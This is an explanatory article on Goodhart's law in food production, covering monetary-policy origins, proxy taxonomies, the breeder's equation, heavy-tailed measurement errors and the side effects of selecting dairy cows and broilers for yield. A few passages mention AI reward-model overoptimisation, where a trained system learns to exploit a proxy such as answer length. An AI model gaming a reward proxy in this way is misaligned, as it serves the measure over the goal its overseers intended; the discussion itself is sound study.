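# Goodhart's law in food production: how optimising a measured trait can defeat the goal behind it

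## What Goodhart's law says, and what food producers measure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the observation about the money supply. The same thing can happen wherever people select or pay for one number in the hope of also getting something else. Food producers have done this and kept records for about a century.

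The supermarket tomato is a familiar case. Growers who truck fruit over long distances need it to arrive whole, so breeders selected high-yielding plants whose fruit stays firm. They gave little weight to flavour. The fruit arrives whole, but many people find that it has little flavour.

The *goal* is what the people setting a target want from it, here a tomato that reaches the shop and is worth eating. The *proxy* is the measured quantity that stands in for the goal, such as firmness or kilograms per plant. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process favours options that score high on the proxy. A breeder who keeps one plant in a thousand, season after season, applies far more of it than one who keeps the better half of the plants for one season, and may do damage with a proxy that was harmless in the milder programme.

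### The law and its wordings

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and many chose to target a monetary aggregate, a total such as cash plus bank deposits, because it seemed more manageable. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income. Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate such a relationship for Britain, and in 1970 it looked stable. The Bank used his result as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down, with the money total growing far faster than incomes could explain. Goodhart put much of the blame on the rule change. Banks that were now free to compete offered such high interest on large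 deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing it again.

Other countries had similar trouble. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's copy of what appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, says that by 1975 the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper theory. The entry also says that authorities who set a target like to show that they have met it, and so may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. Goodhart later told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for the line than for perhaps hundreds of more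 serious articles.

The most quoted version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *'Improving ratings'*, Strathern (1997) was writing about audits of British universities. She pointed out that the auditors examined the institutions' provision for education more than the students' education.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile arrived at a related law, in versions that go back to 1969. According to this law, the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more they will corrupt the statistic and the more its use will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to the test, so the scores no longer measured what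 the pupils knew, and lesson time that could have gone to learning was spent memorising answers. The distortion of the activity itself matters a good deal for farming. A breeder who selects on milk yield alone can change the cows, as well as making yield a poorer guide to which of them are sound.

These wordings mean different things. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies objects that the popular version condemns measures in general, whereas Goodhart spoke of a statistical regularity, which is a relation between two things. A thermostat both measures and targets temperature, and its reading stays reliable. The number of smallpox infections is a sound target for eliminating smallpox. Central banks have mostly given up on intermediate targets and now target inflation itself. Davies concludes that people should target the thing they care about, even if something related is easier to measure,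 but grants that this does not stop cheating.

The logic is right and explains why a merchant who wants a tonne of wheat can safely use a scale, but it is harder for a tomato breeder to apply.

### Why producers use proxies at all

A packing line can weigh a tomato and photograph its colour in a fraction of a second. Judging its flavour takes either tasters, who tire after a limited number of samples, or a laboratory that charges per sample to measure sugars, acids and aroma compounds. A breeder with several thousand seedlings cannot use either method on every plant. Health takes even longer to measure, because nobody knows how many years a cow will stay healthy until those years have passed, and by then her daughters are in the herd. Welfare adds a further difficulty, since observers must agree on what to look for before they can count it.

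Nitrogen is a cheap proxy for protein. Protein is on average about 16 per cent nitrogen by weight, so a laboratory can measure the nitrogen in a sample of milk or flour, multiply by 6.25 (one divided by 0.16), and report the result as protein. The method works well as long as nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein.

A measure may be only a proxy for a goal even when it is named after that goal. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a study that searched patients' records for early signs of stroke and found accidental injuries and colonoscopies among the best predictors, though neither makes sense as a cause. The records showed who had seen a doctor, had the tests and received the billing code, rather than who had suffered a stroke, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care. Farm records can mislead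 in the same way, because a herd's count of udder infections includes only those that somebody noticed and wrote down. Thomas and Uminsky add that metrics tend to be short-term because short-term quantities are easier to collect. For example, a farmer can record this season's yield long before anyone can calculate the length of a cow's working life.

### Trait, heritability, genetic correlation

In breeding, a *trait* is any characteristic that differs between individuals and can be recorded, such as milk yield, fruit firmness or the age at which a hen lays her first egg.

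*Heritability*, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from additive genetic differences, which are the genetic effects that parents pass on dependably. It runs from 0 to 1. A heritability of 0.3 for milk yield means that three tenths of the variation in yield among the cows of a particular population, under the conditions they live in, comes from these differences. The rest comes from feed, weather, illness, luck and genetic effects that do not pass on so simply. People often misread the figure as the share of a cow's milk that her genes produce. Selection on a trait with low heritability makes slow progress because the best animals pass on little of their advantage to their offspring.

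*Genetic correlation* measures how closely the genetic effects on two traits vary together, on a scale from -1 to 1. It arises because one gene can affect several traits, or because genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. If the genes that raise yield also tend to lower fertility, the correlation is negative, and a breeder who selects only for yield will get less fertile cows. Breeders call that side effect a *correlated response*.

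The correlation between two traits in farm records can be the opposite of the genetic one. Suppose cows on well-run farms eat better, and so give more milk and conceive more easily, but the genes for high milk yield reduce fertility. Records pooled across good and bad farms would then show yield and fertility rising together. A breeder who relied on those records and chose high-yielding cows to improve fertility would be selecting for lower fertility.

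### Four mechanisms

That last mistake is one of four that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018, all of which are called Goodhart's law. Garrabrant had listed the four in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Bloom and Nesov summarise that post in *Goodhart's Law*, and Demski and Garrabrant explain the mechanisms at more length in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

In *regressional Goodhart* the proxy is the goal plus error, so picking the highest scores also selects for error. The cow with the highest milk record in the herd is probably a good cow that also had a good year, and her next record will probably be lower. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a basketball team picked on height alone. Tall people play better on average, but the team will be worse than its height suggests. Adjusting each estimate towards the average can correct this overestimate, but it does not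 necessarily lead to a better choice of players.

*Causal Goodhart* covers cases where the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Red tomatoes are usually ripe, but a packer who turns green ones red with ethylene gas does not add the sugars they would have gained from more days on the vine. The same problem occurs in machine learning with reward models, which are trained on human judgements and whose scores are used to train another model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study, gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the system trained on it will produce longer answers that are no better.

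Selection can also push a population beyond the range in which the correlation was observed, which is called *extremal Goodhart*. In an ordinary flock, a chick that gains weight quickly is usually healthy, but birds from lines with extreme growth may become too heavy for their legs. Demski and Garrabrant stress that this failure can come with little or no warning, because mild selection stays within the range where the proxy works.

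*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with a different aim, who raises the proxy because it is rewarded. For example, a dealer waters down milk and adds a nitrogen-rich chemical so that the protein test still gives a good reading. In food production this mechanism comes from people, since cows and tomato plants don't try to manipulate the breeder's records.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. They rightly warn against assuming that a cure for one cures the rest. The order fits the machines they have in mind better than it fits a market, where the adversarial kind can appear at once. A dealer can water the milk on the first day that buyers pay by the litre.

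### Failure, trade-off, or a cost to somebody else

A disappointing result can have causes other than a failed proxy. Thomas and Uminsky repeat a comparison by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who likens video recommendations to an automated school cafeteria that detects that children like sweet, fatty and salty food and loads the next plate as soon as the last is empty. If the school wanted well-nourished children and took empty plates as the sign of them, it has missed its goal, and this is a *proxy failure*. If the school knew the food would be poorer but chose it so that more children would eat lunch, that is an *accepted trade-off*, and one can disagree with the choice without thinking that the measurement went wrong. If a caterer runs the cafeteria and earns money by the plate, the caterer has met its own goal, although the children are worse off.

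The bland tomato can be any of these. It is a proxy failure if the breeder meant to produce fruit that people enjoy, and a trade-off if the breeder knew that flavour would suffer and judged a long shelf life worth it. A grower paid by the kilogram for undamaged fruit may lose nothing, in which case the loss falls on the eater. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the person who set the target wanted and what they knew at the time. Breeders can learn of some side effects in advance by estimating genetic correlations. A decline in fertility may come as a surprise before anyone has estimated its correlation with yield, but a breeding organisation that still selects for yield alone after the estimate is published has chosen to accept that decline.

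Many cases combine a proxy failure with harm to others. A lame cow suffers, and her owner also loses milk and pays the vet. Harm to others can also affect the target-setter later, if shoppers stop buying or a legislature steps in. The two problems are still worth separating because they have different remedies. Better measurement can fix a proxy failure, because the person choosing wants the result that the better measure tracks. It does much less about harm to the animal or the public, because the person choosing has no reason to use the new figure unless a price or a law provides one.

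### How complete the failure is

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a single mechanism, proxy failure, lies behind Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and several related ideas. Whenever people reward or select on an imperfect proxy, they create a pressure that tends to make it a worse approximation of the goal. This claim is more careful than the popular wording, in which a measure "ceases to be" good, as if it lost all its value. The paper develops the idea for neuroscience, economics and ecology. Because the mechanism covers selection as well as incentives, it should also apply to plant and animal breeding, where a proxy can get worse without any dishonesty. In a mixed herd, for instance, low yield may help a farmer to spot sick cows. After long selection for yield, nearly every cow milks heavily, healthy or not,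 so yield helps much less.

John and colleagues also note that the failure is often only partial, because the pressure to optimise a measure can meet resistance. Shoppers will accept a bland tomato but not a rotten one, so a breeder who ignores flavour still has to produce a tomato that people will buy.

How badly optimising a measure backfires depends partly on the errors in the measurement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measured score as the true value plus an error. If the errors follow the ordinary bell curve, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law appears. If enormous errors are common enough, and more common than enormous true values, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the best-scoring options. Honest milk records probably resemble the first case. A nitrogen reading that anyone can raise with a cheap chemical is closer to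 the second, so the highest readings deserve the most suspicion.

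## Selecting on a noisy measurement

A farmer who keeps the cows with the highest milk records is selecting partly for good luck, which their calves do not inherit. This is an example of regressional Goodhart. Breeders have had an equation for this effect since about 1940, so they can calculate how far the offspring will fall short before they select any animals.

### The breeder's equation

A cow's record, taken as a deviation from the herd average, is P = A + E, where A is her *breeding value* (the part from additive genetic effects) and E is everything else. If A and E are independent, Var(P) = Var(A) + Var(E), and heritability is h² = Var(A)/Var(P).

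A calf gets half its genes from each parent, so its expected breeding value is the average of its parents' breeding values. The breeder knows only the average of the parents' records. Predicting the calf from that average requires the slope of a regression line, which is the covariance between offspring and parental average divided by the variance of the parental average. The covariance is ½Var(A) and the variance is ½Var(P), as Iowa State University's *Selection Response* sets out, so the slope is h². Averaging over all the chosen parents gives

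R = h²S

The *selection differential* S is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average of their own generation. The *response* R is the amount by which their offspring exceed that same average. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, credits the American animal breeder Jay Lush with the equation relating R to S.

S depends on how much the records vary and on how few animals the breeder keeps. If the records follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the breeder keeps every animal above a cut-off, then S = iσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the records. The *selection intensity*, i, is how far the chosen animals' average record lies above the average for all the animals, measured in standard deviations. It equals the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction kept. For the top 5 per cent, this is 0.103/0.05, or about 2.06.

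Suppose that milk yield has a standard deviation of 1,000 kg and a heritability of 0.3. With the intensities that Walsh lists, the equation gives these leads over the herd average:

| Share of animals kept | Intensity i | Lead of the parents (kg) | Lead of the offspring (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 800 | 240 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 1,400 | 420 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 2,060 | 620 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2,670 | 800 |
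| 0.5% | 2.89 | 2,890 | 870 |

When the top 5 per cent are selected, the parents beat the average by about 2,060 kg, and their offspring beat it by about 620 kg. The other 1,440 kg of the parents' advantage came from circumstances they could not pass on. These figures assume equally strong selection on both sexes, but bulls have no milk yield to select on. If the breeder selects only the cows and takes bulls at random, S is the average of 2,060 kg and zero, and the offspring gain only about 310 kg.

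The shortfall grows as selection becomes stricter, but so does the gain. No row of the table has a lower offspring yield than the row above it, so a breeder who wants more milk has no reason to stop at a moderate cut-off. (What the extra milk does to the cow's fertility or health is a separate problem.)

In 1897, the plants in an Illinois maize selection experiment averaged 4.78 per cent oil, and the 24 chosen as parents averaged 5.2. Their offspring averaged 5.1, according to LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*. The parents were 0.42 points above the original average and the offspring 0.32 points above it, which implies a heritability of about 0.76. Breeders kept selecting, and the high-oil line rose from 4.7 per cent in 1896 to 22.1 per cent in 2004, well outside the range of the original plants.

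The equation is reliable for one generation at a time. Walsh explains that selection reduces the genetic variance, so both h² and S can change and breeders have to estimate them again. The response can also start in the wrong direction if a mother's trait affects her offspring other than through genes. Walsh gives the example of litter size in mice, which has a heritability of 0.11 and a slightly stronger negative effect of the mother's litter size on her daughters'. After one round of selection for larger litters, litters at first get smaller. The genetic gain appears only in later generations, once the maternal effect has faded, so breeders can't judge the programme by its first generation.

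### Shrinking the estimates

The shortfall does hurt a buyer who pays for a calf as if it had inherited all of its mother's advantage. Shrinking the record towards the average before using it corrects for this. With h² = 0.3, a cow that gave 2,060 kg more than the herd average gets an estimated breeding value of 620 kg.

Breeders usually do this with *best linear unbiased prediction*, or BLUP, which estimates the breeding values of all animals together. Gianola, Cecchinato and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Complex Traits*, give its simplest form as

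ĝ = (I + λK⁻¹)⁻¹y, with λ = (1 − h²)/h²

where y is the list of records as deviations from the average, ĝ is the list of estimated breeding values, I is the identity matrix and K is a table of how closely the animals are related. For unrelated animals K equals I, and the formula reduces to multiplying each record by h². For relatives, K lets the record of one animal inform the estimate for another, so a bull can have an estimate based on his daughters' milk.

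The correction can be large. Gianola and colleagues estimated a heritability of only 0.074 for the milk that 991 Italian Brown Swiss cows gave on a single test day. If a cow gave 10 kg more than average that day, a breeder who knew nothing about her relatives would attribute only about 0.7 kg of the difference to her genes.

Shrinkage can change the order of the cows only when some records are more reliable than others and so get different multipliers. Suppose one cow is 1,500 kg above average in her only lactation, and another is 1,200 kg above average over three. If the right multipliers are 0.3 and 0.5, their estimates are 450 and 600 kg, and the second cow is the better choice. According to teaching notes from the University of New England in Australia, after correct shrinkage a difference of one kilogram in estimated breeding value corresponds on average to one kilogram in true breeding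 value. The average estimate for the chosen parents is then an unbiased forecast of what they will pass on.

### Light and heavy tails

All this assumed a bell curve. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang examined what happens without it in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between the two. In the milk example M is the record, G the breeding value and ξ the effect of circumstances. They then ask how strongly M and G correlate among the options with the highest M. If the correlation falls to about zero, they call it *weak Goodhart*, and further selection is useless. If it becomes negative, they call it *strong Goodhart*, and further selection does harm.

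The answer depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. With normal distributions the correlation falls towards zero, but very slowly. In the milk example it is 0.55 in the whole herd, about 0.24 among the top 5 per cent of cows and about 0.20 among the top 1 per cent. A breeder who looked only at elite cows might conclude that records are nearly worthless, even though those cows were chosen by their records. The expected breeding value rises with the record across the whole range.

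An error with a heavier tail can stop this rise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang first consider a goal with a fixed maximum and an exponentially distributed error. Once the cut-off is above that maximum, an option can pass only if its error makes up the difference. Among the options that pass, the error exceeds the amount needed by the same average, whether the option is good or bad. Raising the cut-off further therefore no longer separates good options from bad, and the expected goal stays level.

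If the errors follow a *power law*, very large errors are much more common, and an option that needs a larger error to pass tends to land further above the line when it passes. Poor options need larger errors than good ones, so they get a disproportionate share of the very highest scores.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory grades flour samples whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Its readings are always at least half a point too high. One error in eight exceeds 1 point and one in 8,000 exceeds 10 points (the chance of an error exceeding x points is 0.125/x³). Across all samples, the correlation between reading and true quality is 0.99.

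| Lowest reading accepted | Share of samples accepted | Their average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | about 1 in 2 | 7.4 |
| 10.5 | 1 in 40 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 1 in 660 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 1 in 21,000 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 1 in 710,000 | 5.6 |

A buyer who takes the flour with the top fortieth of readings gets excellent flour, but one who accepts only the highest reading in a million gets flour hardly better than a random sample, which would average 5. The expected quality does not fall below that average, because the errors in this model are independent of quality. The laboratory could avoid most of the damage by rejecting readings that no real flour could produce.

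The tail of the goal's distribution matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if excellent options are more common than enormous errors, the measure becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies their result to machine learning, where the options are candidate models and heavy selection can favour those with the largest gap between the measure and the goal. Training against a reward model raises the same concern.

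El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on selection. At a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, it may be counterproductive to select fewer than the top 49 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit applies to heavy-tailed errors. As a general rule it would rule out most animal breeding, since the milk record in the example has a correlation of only 0.55 with breeding value. Even for heavy-tailed errors the limit is not exact. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law distribution as well as the error, selection became harmful only at about one option in four million, rather than near the one in 256 expected from the limit.

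### When the error depends on the goal

Errors in farm records can depend on the animal, because farmers may give better feed and care to the cows they think are best. In *Attenuating effects of preferential treatment with Student-t mixed linear models* (1998), Strandén and Gianola simulated four herds in which a cow's chance of such treatment increased with a quantity correlated with her true breeding value.

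Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. For normal distributions they find that, at a high cut-off m, the expected goal is about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. With c = 0 the fraction is a/(a + b), which is the heritability, so the breeder's equation is a special case. The correlation between measure and goal still fades among the top scores, but the goal keeps growing, and they call this outcome *benign*.

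Their result requires the goal to vary more than the discrepancy. Milk yield with a heritability of 0.3 does not meet that condition, because a is 0.3 and b is 0.7 in units of the total variance. The fraction can be negative if c is below −0.3, which corresponds to a correlation below about −0.65 between breeding value and circumstances. A farmer would have to favour the genetically worst cows quite consistently to produce that, for instance by giving most of the extra feed to the weakest animals. This seems unlikely within one herd, but a breeder who pools records from many farms should check for it, because raw yields could favour the wrong animals if the farms with the poorest stock also have the best feed.

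Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is low. As the cut-off rises, the expected goal falls below the average and towards zero, its lowest possible value. In their example a lighter tail makes it fall faster, so the weight of the tail is a poor guide to the danger when error and goal are linked. This is a single constructed example, but adulteration could plausibly resemble it, since the worst milk needs the largest dose of additive to pass a test.

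### Which food measurements have heavy tails

Errors in honestly kept farm records can have heavier tails than breeders' standard methods assume. Kizilkaya, Garrick and colleagues (2010), in *Use of linear mixed models for genetic evaluation of gestation length*, analysed gestation length and birth weight for 7,883 Italian Piemontese cattle. They fitted the errors with Student's t, a family of bell-shaped curves whose tails get heavier as a number called the degrees of freedom falls. The curve is practically normal above about 30 degrees of freedom, and the estimate for the cattle was 3.7.

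This changed which bulls ranked highest. Of the 100 top-ranked sires under the normal model, 82 were also top-ranked under the heavy-tailed model for gestation length, and 75 for birth weight. Gianola and colleagues cite a similar result for more than 20,000 weight gains in cattle. Rankings from the two kinds of model had correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 across all animals, but only 0.29 to 0.57 within the top tenth, from which a breeder would choose.

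Even so, these records differ greatly from the flour example. Birth weights ran from 22 to 56 kg, and a clerk would reject an entry of 400 kg, so the recorded values can't be extremely large. When Kizilkaya and colleagues simulated errors with 4 degrees of freedom, the normal model's estimates still had correlations of 0.87 and 0.90 with the sires' true genetic effects on the two traits. The heavy-tailed model, which gives less weight to records far from their predicted values, raised these correlations to 0.90 and 0.92. It did no worse than the normal model when the simulated errors were normal.

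For most other food measurements, we have to infer the shape of the tail. Weights from a maintained scale probably have light tails, as do averages over many fruits from the same plot. Heavy tails are more likely where one mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point or a mixed-up ear tag, can change a figure by any amount. Tests for mould toxins in grain may also have heavy tails, because a few badly infected kernels can dominate the result from a small sample. Fraud could produce the heaviest tails, because the person committing it chooses the size of the error.

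Averaging repeated measurements gives only limited protection against such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that averaging several measures reduces the typical error but leaves a tail as heavy as the heaviest among them. If one of five laboratories reports 500 for a sample that the others put near 10, the average is about 108, while the median is still near 10.

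## Milk, growth and litter size: what single-trait selection did to livestock

Even an accurate milk record can mislead a breeder, because the genes that raise a cow's yield also affect the rest of her body. Selecting hard for one trait therefore changes others, including some that nobody has measured. The fullest evidence comes from dairy cows, pigs and broilers (chickens raised for meat). Researchers have kept some lines of cows and broilers unselected for decades, so they can compare them with modern animals in the same barn.

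### How selecting on one trait moves another

Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, drew on more than 100 references about broilers, pigs and dairy cattle. They give the standard formula for the correlated response:

CR = i · h(x) · h(y) · r · σ(y)

Here x is the trait the breeder selects on, y is the other trait, and i is the selection intensity, as in the breeder's equation. The terms h(x) and h(y) are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ(y) is the standard deviation of y in the records.

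The formula follows from the breeder's equation. Selection on x raises the average breeding value for x by i·h(x) genetic standard deviations. The average breeding value for y changes by r times that number of its own genetic standard deviations, each equal to h(y)·σ(y).

Suppose that milk yield has a heritability of 0.3, fertility has a heritability of 0.04 and the genetic correlation between them is −0.3. If the breeder keeps the top 5 per cent of animals for yield, with equally strong selection on both sexes, then

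CR = 2.06 × 0.548 × 0.2 × (−0.3) × σ(y) ≈ −0.07σ(y)

Fertility falls by 0.07 standard deviations per generation, while milk yield rises by 0.62. If the farm measures fertility as the number of days from calving to conception, and the standard deviation is 60 days, cows take about four days longer to conceive after one generation. A wet spring or a new herdsman could have the same effect. Even under constant conditions, a standard statistical test would need about 3,400 cows from each generation to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. After ten generations, which take decades in cattle, the delay is about 40 days if the terms in the formula stay the same. About 35 cows from each end of the period would then be enough to detect it.

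Better feeding on well-run farms can also hide the decline in the records. To show by how much, Rauw and colleagues split the correlation that appears in records, r(p), into a genetic and an environmental part:

r(p) = h(x)·h(y)·r + e(x)·e(y)·r(e), with e = √(1 − h²)

In the example, the genetic part is only −0.03 because fertility has low heritability. If good feeding produces an environmental correlation r(e) of just 0.1, the environmental part is +0.08 and the correlation in the records is +0.05.

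A breeder who knows about the problem still needs a good estimate of the genetic correlation, r. Rauw and colleagues warn that these estimates usually have large sampling errors and can differ between populations.

### Limited resources

The formula does not explain why genes for milk should reduce fertility. One explanation is *resource allocation theory*, which Beilharz and colleagues developed in the early 1990s. An animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients to divide among growth, reproduction and the upkeep of its body. According to the theory, natural selection continues until animals use all the resources in their environment as efficiently as they can. If a breeder then selects for more milk, the extra resources have to come from another function.

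Selecting cows for milk yield alone may weaken their defence against disease. Rauw (2012), in *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective*, reports that each degree Celsius of fever raises an animal's energy use by 7 to 15 per cent. A cow that already puts nearly all her spare energy into milk may have trouble meeting that extra demand.

A dairy cow could also eat more. Better access to feed can help her until resources become limiting again, according to *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare of dairy cows*. Experiments can test how far this softens the trade-off. In *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection*, Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021) surveyed those that measured how much energy animals spend on maintenance. If the theory applied strictly, highly productive animals should spend less on maintenance.

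Animals bred for higher production often did not use less energy for maintenance. A survey by Douhard and colleagues found no difference in 10 of 21 comparisons between animals bred for different growth. Fast-growing poultry used less in about two thirds of the comparisons, but fast-growing pigs used more in all four. In all six comparisons of breeding females, those bred for more milk, eggs or offspring used more, as one would expect if they had eaten more. The survey also found no consistent link between low maintenance energy and poor health or reproduction.

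All these animals had rich feed and could eat as much as they liked, so we can learn little from the survey about farms where feed is scarce or expensive. Even with unlimited feed, many cows cannot eat enough in the weeks after calving and draw on their body fat to make milk. Rauw and colleagues cite a study that scored cows for fatness on a scale from 1 to 5. Cows giving more than 12,000 kg of milk lost 0.64 points in early lactation, compared with 0.38 for cows giving less than 6,000 kg. Cows also have limited time, and Douhard and colleagues note that those bred for high yields spend more of the day eating and less of it lying down.

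The theory gives good reason to expect side effects when feed or time runs short, but it does not reliably predict which trait will suffer, so breeders have to measure the other traits to find out.

### Dairy cows

From 1964 to 2004, the average milk yield of US Holsteins, the dominant dairy breed, rose by 79 per cent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg a year. By the end of that period, a cow took about 30 days longer to conceive. Feed, housing and herd size also changed in those years, so these trends alone cannot show that breeding was responsible.

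A University of Minnesota herd provides a better test because it includes one line of Holsteins that nobody has selected since 1964 and another that the university continuously selected for milk, both under the same management. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trends in both. Differences in management can't explain why only the selected line became less fertile. The comparison doesn't show whether better feeding or closer attention could have reduced the gap.

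Ma and colleagues also compared the DNA of unselected and modern cows at 45,878 markers. Over the 40 years, variant frequencies at about 40 per cent of the markers had changed by at least ten percentage points. The regions under selection contained or lay near 198 genes with a known role in fertility. In those regions, variants that raised milk yield tended to lower the pregnancy rate, more strongly than across the genome as a whole. They conclude that variants harmful to fertility had spread along with variants that raised yield. The list of genes is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two lines of cows, because a gene can affect fertility without the variant that spread being harmful.

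Earlier selection experiments gave less uniform results. Rauw and colleagues list four:

| Cows | Years of selection | Milk, selected and control cows | Fertility, selected and control cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,056 Jerseys | 17 | 6,594 and 5,528 kg (first lactation) | 110 and 99 days from calving to conception |
| 625 Holsteins | 16 | 9,100 and 6,883 kg | no significant difference in the trend of days to conception |
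| 187 Holsteins | 19 | 5,454 and 4,944 kg (26 weeks) | 1.9 and 1.8 inseminations, not a significant difference |
| 20 Holsteins | 20 | 10,814 and 6,912 kg | 217 and 74 days from calving to conception |

The most dramatic result comes from only 20 cows, so the size of the effect deserves little weight, but the timing is informative. The selected cows started to ovulate about as early as the others (31 days after calving against 29) but first showed signs of heat much later (66 days against 43). The experimenters suggested that high yield may suppress the behaviour that shows a cow is ready for insemination.

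If so, a genetic change could do more harm on a farm where nobody has time to watch the cows. Humblot (2018), in *From clinics to (cow)mics*, describes how French herds grew while the labour to look after them shrank, even though successful artificial insemination still depended on spotting heat. Fertility after insemination fell steadily from the 1970s to 2000 in France and other dairy countries. Humblot attributes the decline mainly to selection for milk traits, and reports strong negative genetic links between milk and reproduction in all French dairy breeds. The reduced labour per cow probably made the decline worse.

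Management can also distort the records. Farmers may deliberately inseminate a high-yielding cow later, or give her more attempts before culling her, which lengthens her recorded time to conception even if she is no less fertile. On the other hand, many data sets leave out the least fertile cows because they include only those that conceived and calved normally. Even so, the genetic correlations that Rauw and colleagues collected between milk yield and days to conception are all positive, from 0.15 to 0.68, so genes for more milk are associated with longer delays.

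According to a review that Rauw and colleagues cite, farm records from before 1970 showed little or no association between milk yield and fertility, while studies after 1975 more often found that high-yielding cows were less fertile. A breeder who looked at the records in 1965 would therefore have had little reason to worry about fertility. The shift looks like extremal Goodhart, although changes in management could have produced some of it.

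Artificial insemination allowed a few popular bulls to father very large numbers of calves. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock*, say that the resulting inbreeding also lowered fertility. Inbreeding could have done this even if the genes for milk had no effect on reproduction.

Health got worse in some respects but not in others. *Health Treatment Cost of Holsteins in Eight High-Performance Herds* cites an experiment in which cows selected for milk cost $28.22 more to treat in their first lactation than cows from an unselected line. Udder infections were the largest item it reports. The genetic correlations in Rauw and colleagues' review suggest that cows bred for higher yields are at greater risk of leg problems and ketosis, a disorder caused by burning too much body fat. But the same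 correlations point to fewer ovarian cysts and displaced stomachs, and one 23-year experiment found no significant difference in difficult calvings.

### Broilers

Researchers at the University of Alberta compared three strains of chicken, with 180 chicks from each. Two came from flocks that breeders had left unselected since 1957 and 1978, and the third was the Ross 308, a commercial broiler from 2005. All the birds ate the same modern feed. At 56 days, the 1957, 1978 and 2005 birds weighed on average 905, 1,808 and 4,202 g, respectively.

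Because the birds shared their feed and housing, their genes must account for nearly all of the difference. Feed has also improved since the 1950s, so the experiment does not show that genes produced all of the increase in growth on farms. Rauw and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which genetics accounted for 85 to 90 per cent of the increase in body weight. The genetic share seems to be lower for dairy cows. *(Co)variance components and genetics parameter estimation for linear traits in Holstein cattle* cites an estimate that genetics contributed 56 per cent of the rise in milk yield between 1957 and 2007.

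The modern broilers also needed less feed to gain weight. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* gives 2.85 g of feed per gram of weight gain for the 1957 strain and 1.92 g for the 2005 strain. The older birds spilled some of their feed, so the real gap was somewhat smaller. The bird's shape has also changed. The main breast muscle makes up nearly 18 per cent of body mass in a modern broiler at five weeks, compared with about 9 per cent in a line unselected since the 1950s, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*.

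The birds' legs and hearts have had to support this extra muscle. Rauw and colleagues describe a study that compared a commercial strain from 1991 with birds descended from a 1957 population. By 42 days, 9.7 per cent of the commercial birds had died, against 2.2 per cent of the others. After the third week, most of the commercial birds' deaths involved leg problems, sudden death or ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that often accompanies heart failure. A defect in the growing end of the shin bone affected 47.5 per cent of the commercial birds and 1.2 per cent of the others. The two strains came from different original populations, so some of these differences may have existed before the selection.

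Another experiment in the review compared a line selected for body weight with one selected for low feed conversion, meaning little feed per gram of gain. Both traits are worth money to a producer, but selection for weight did far more damage. The bone defect was severe in 28 per cent of males in the body-weight line and 3 per cent in the feed-conversion line, and death rates were 7.4 and 2.0 per cent respectively.

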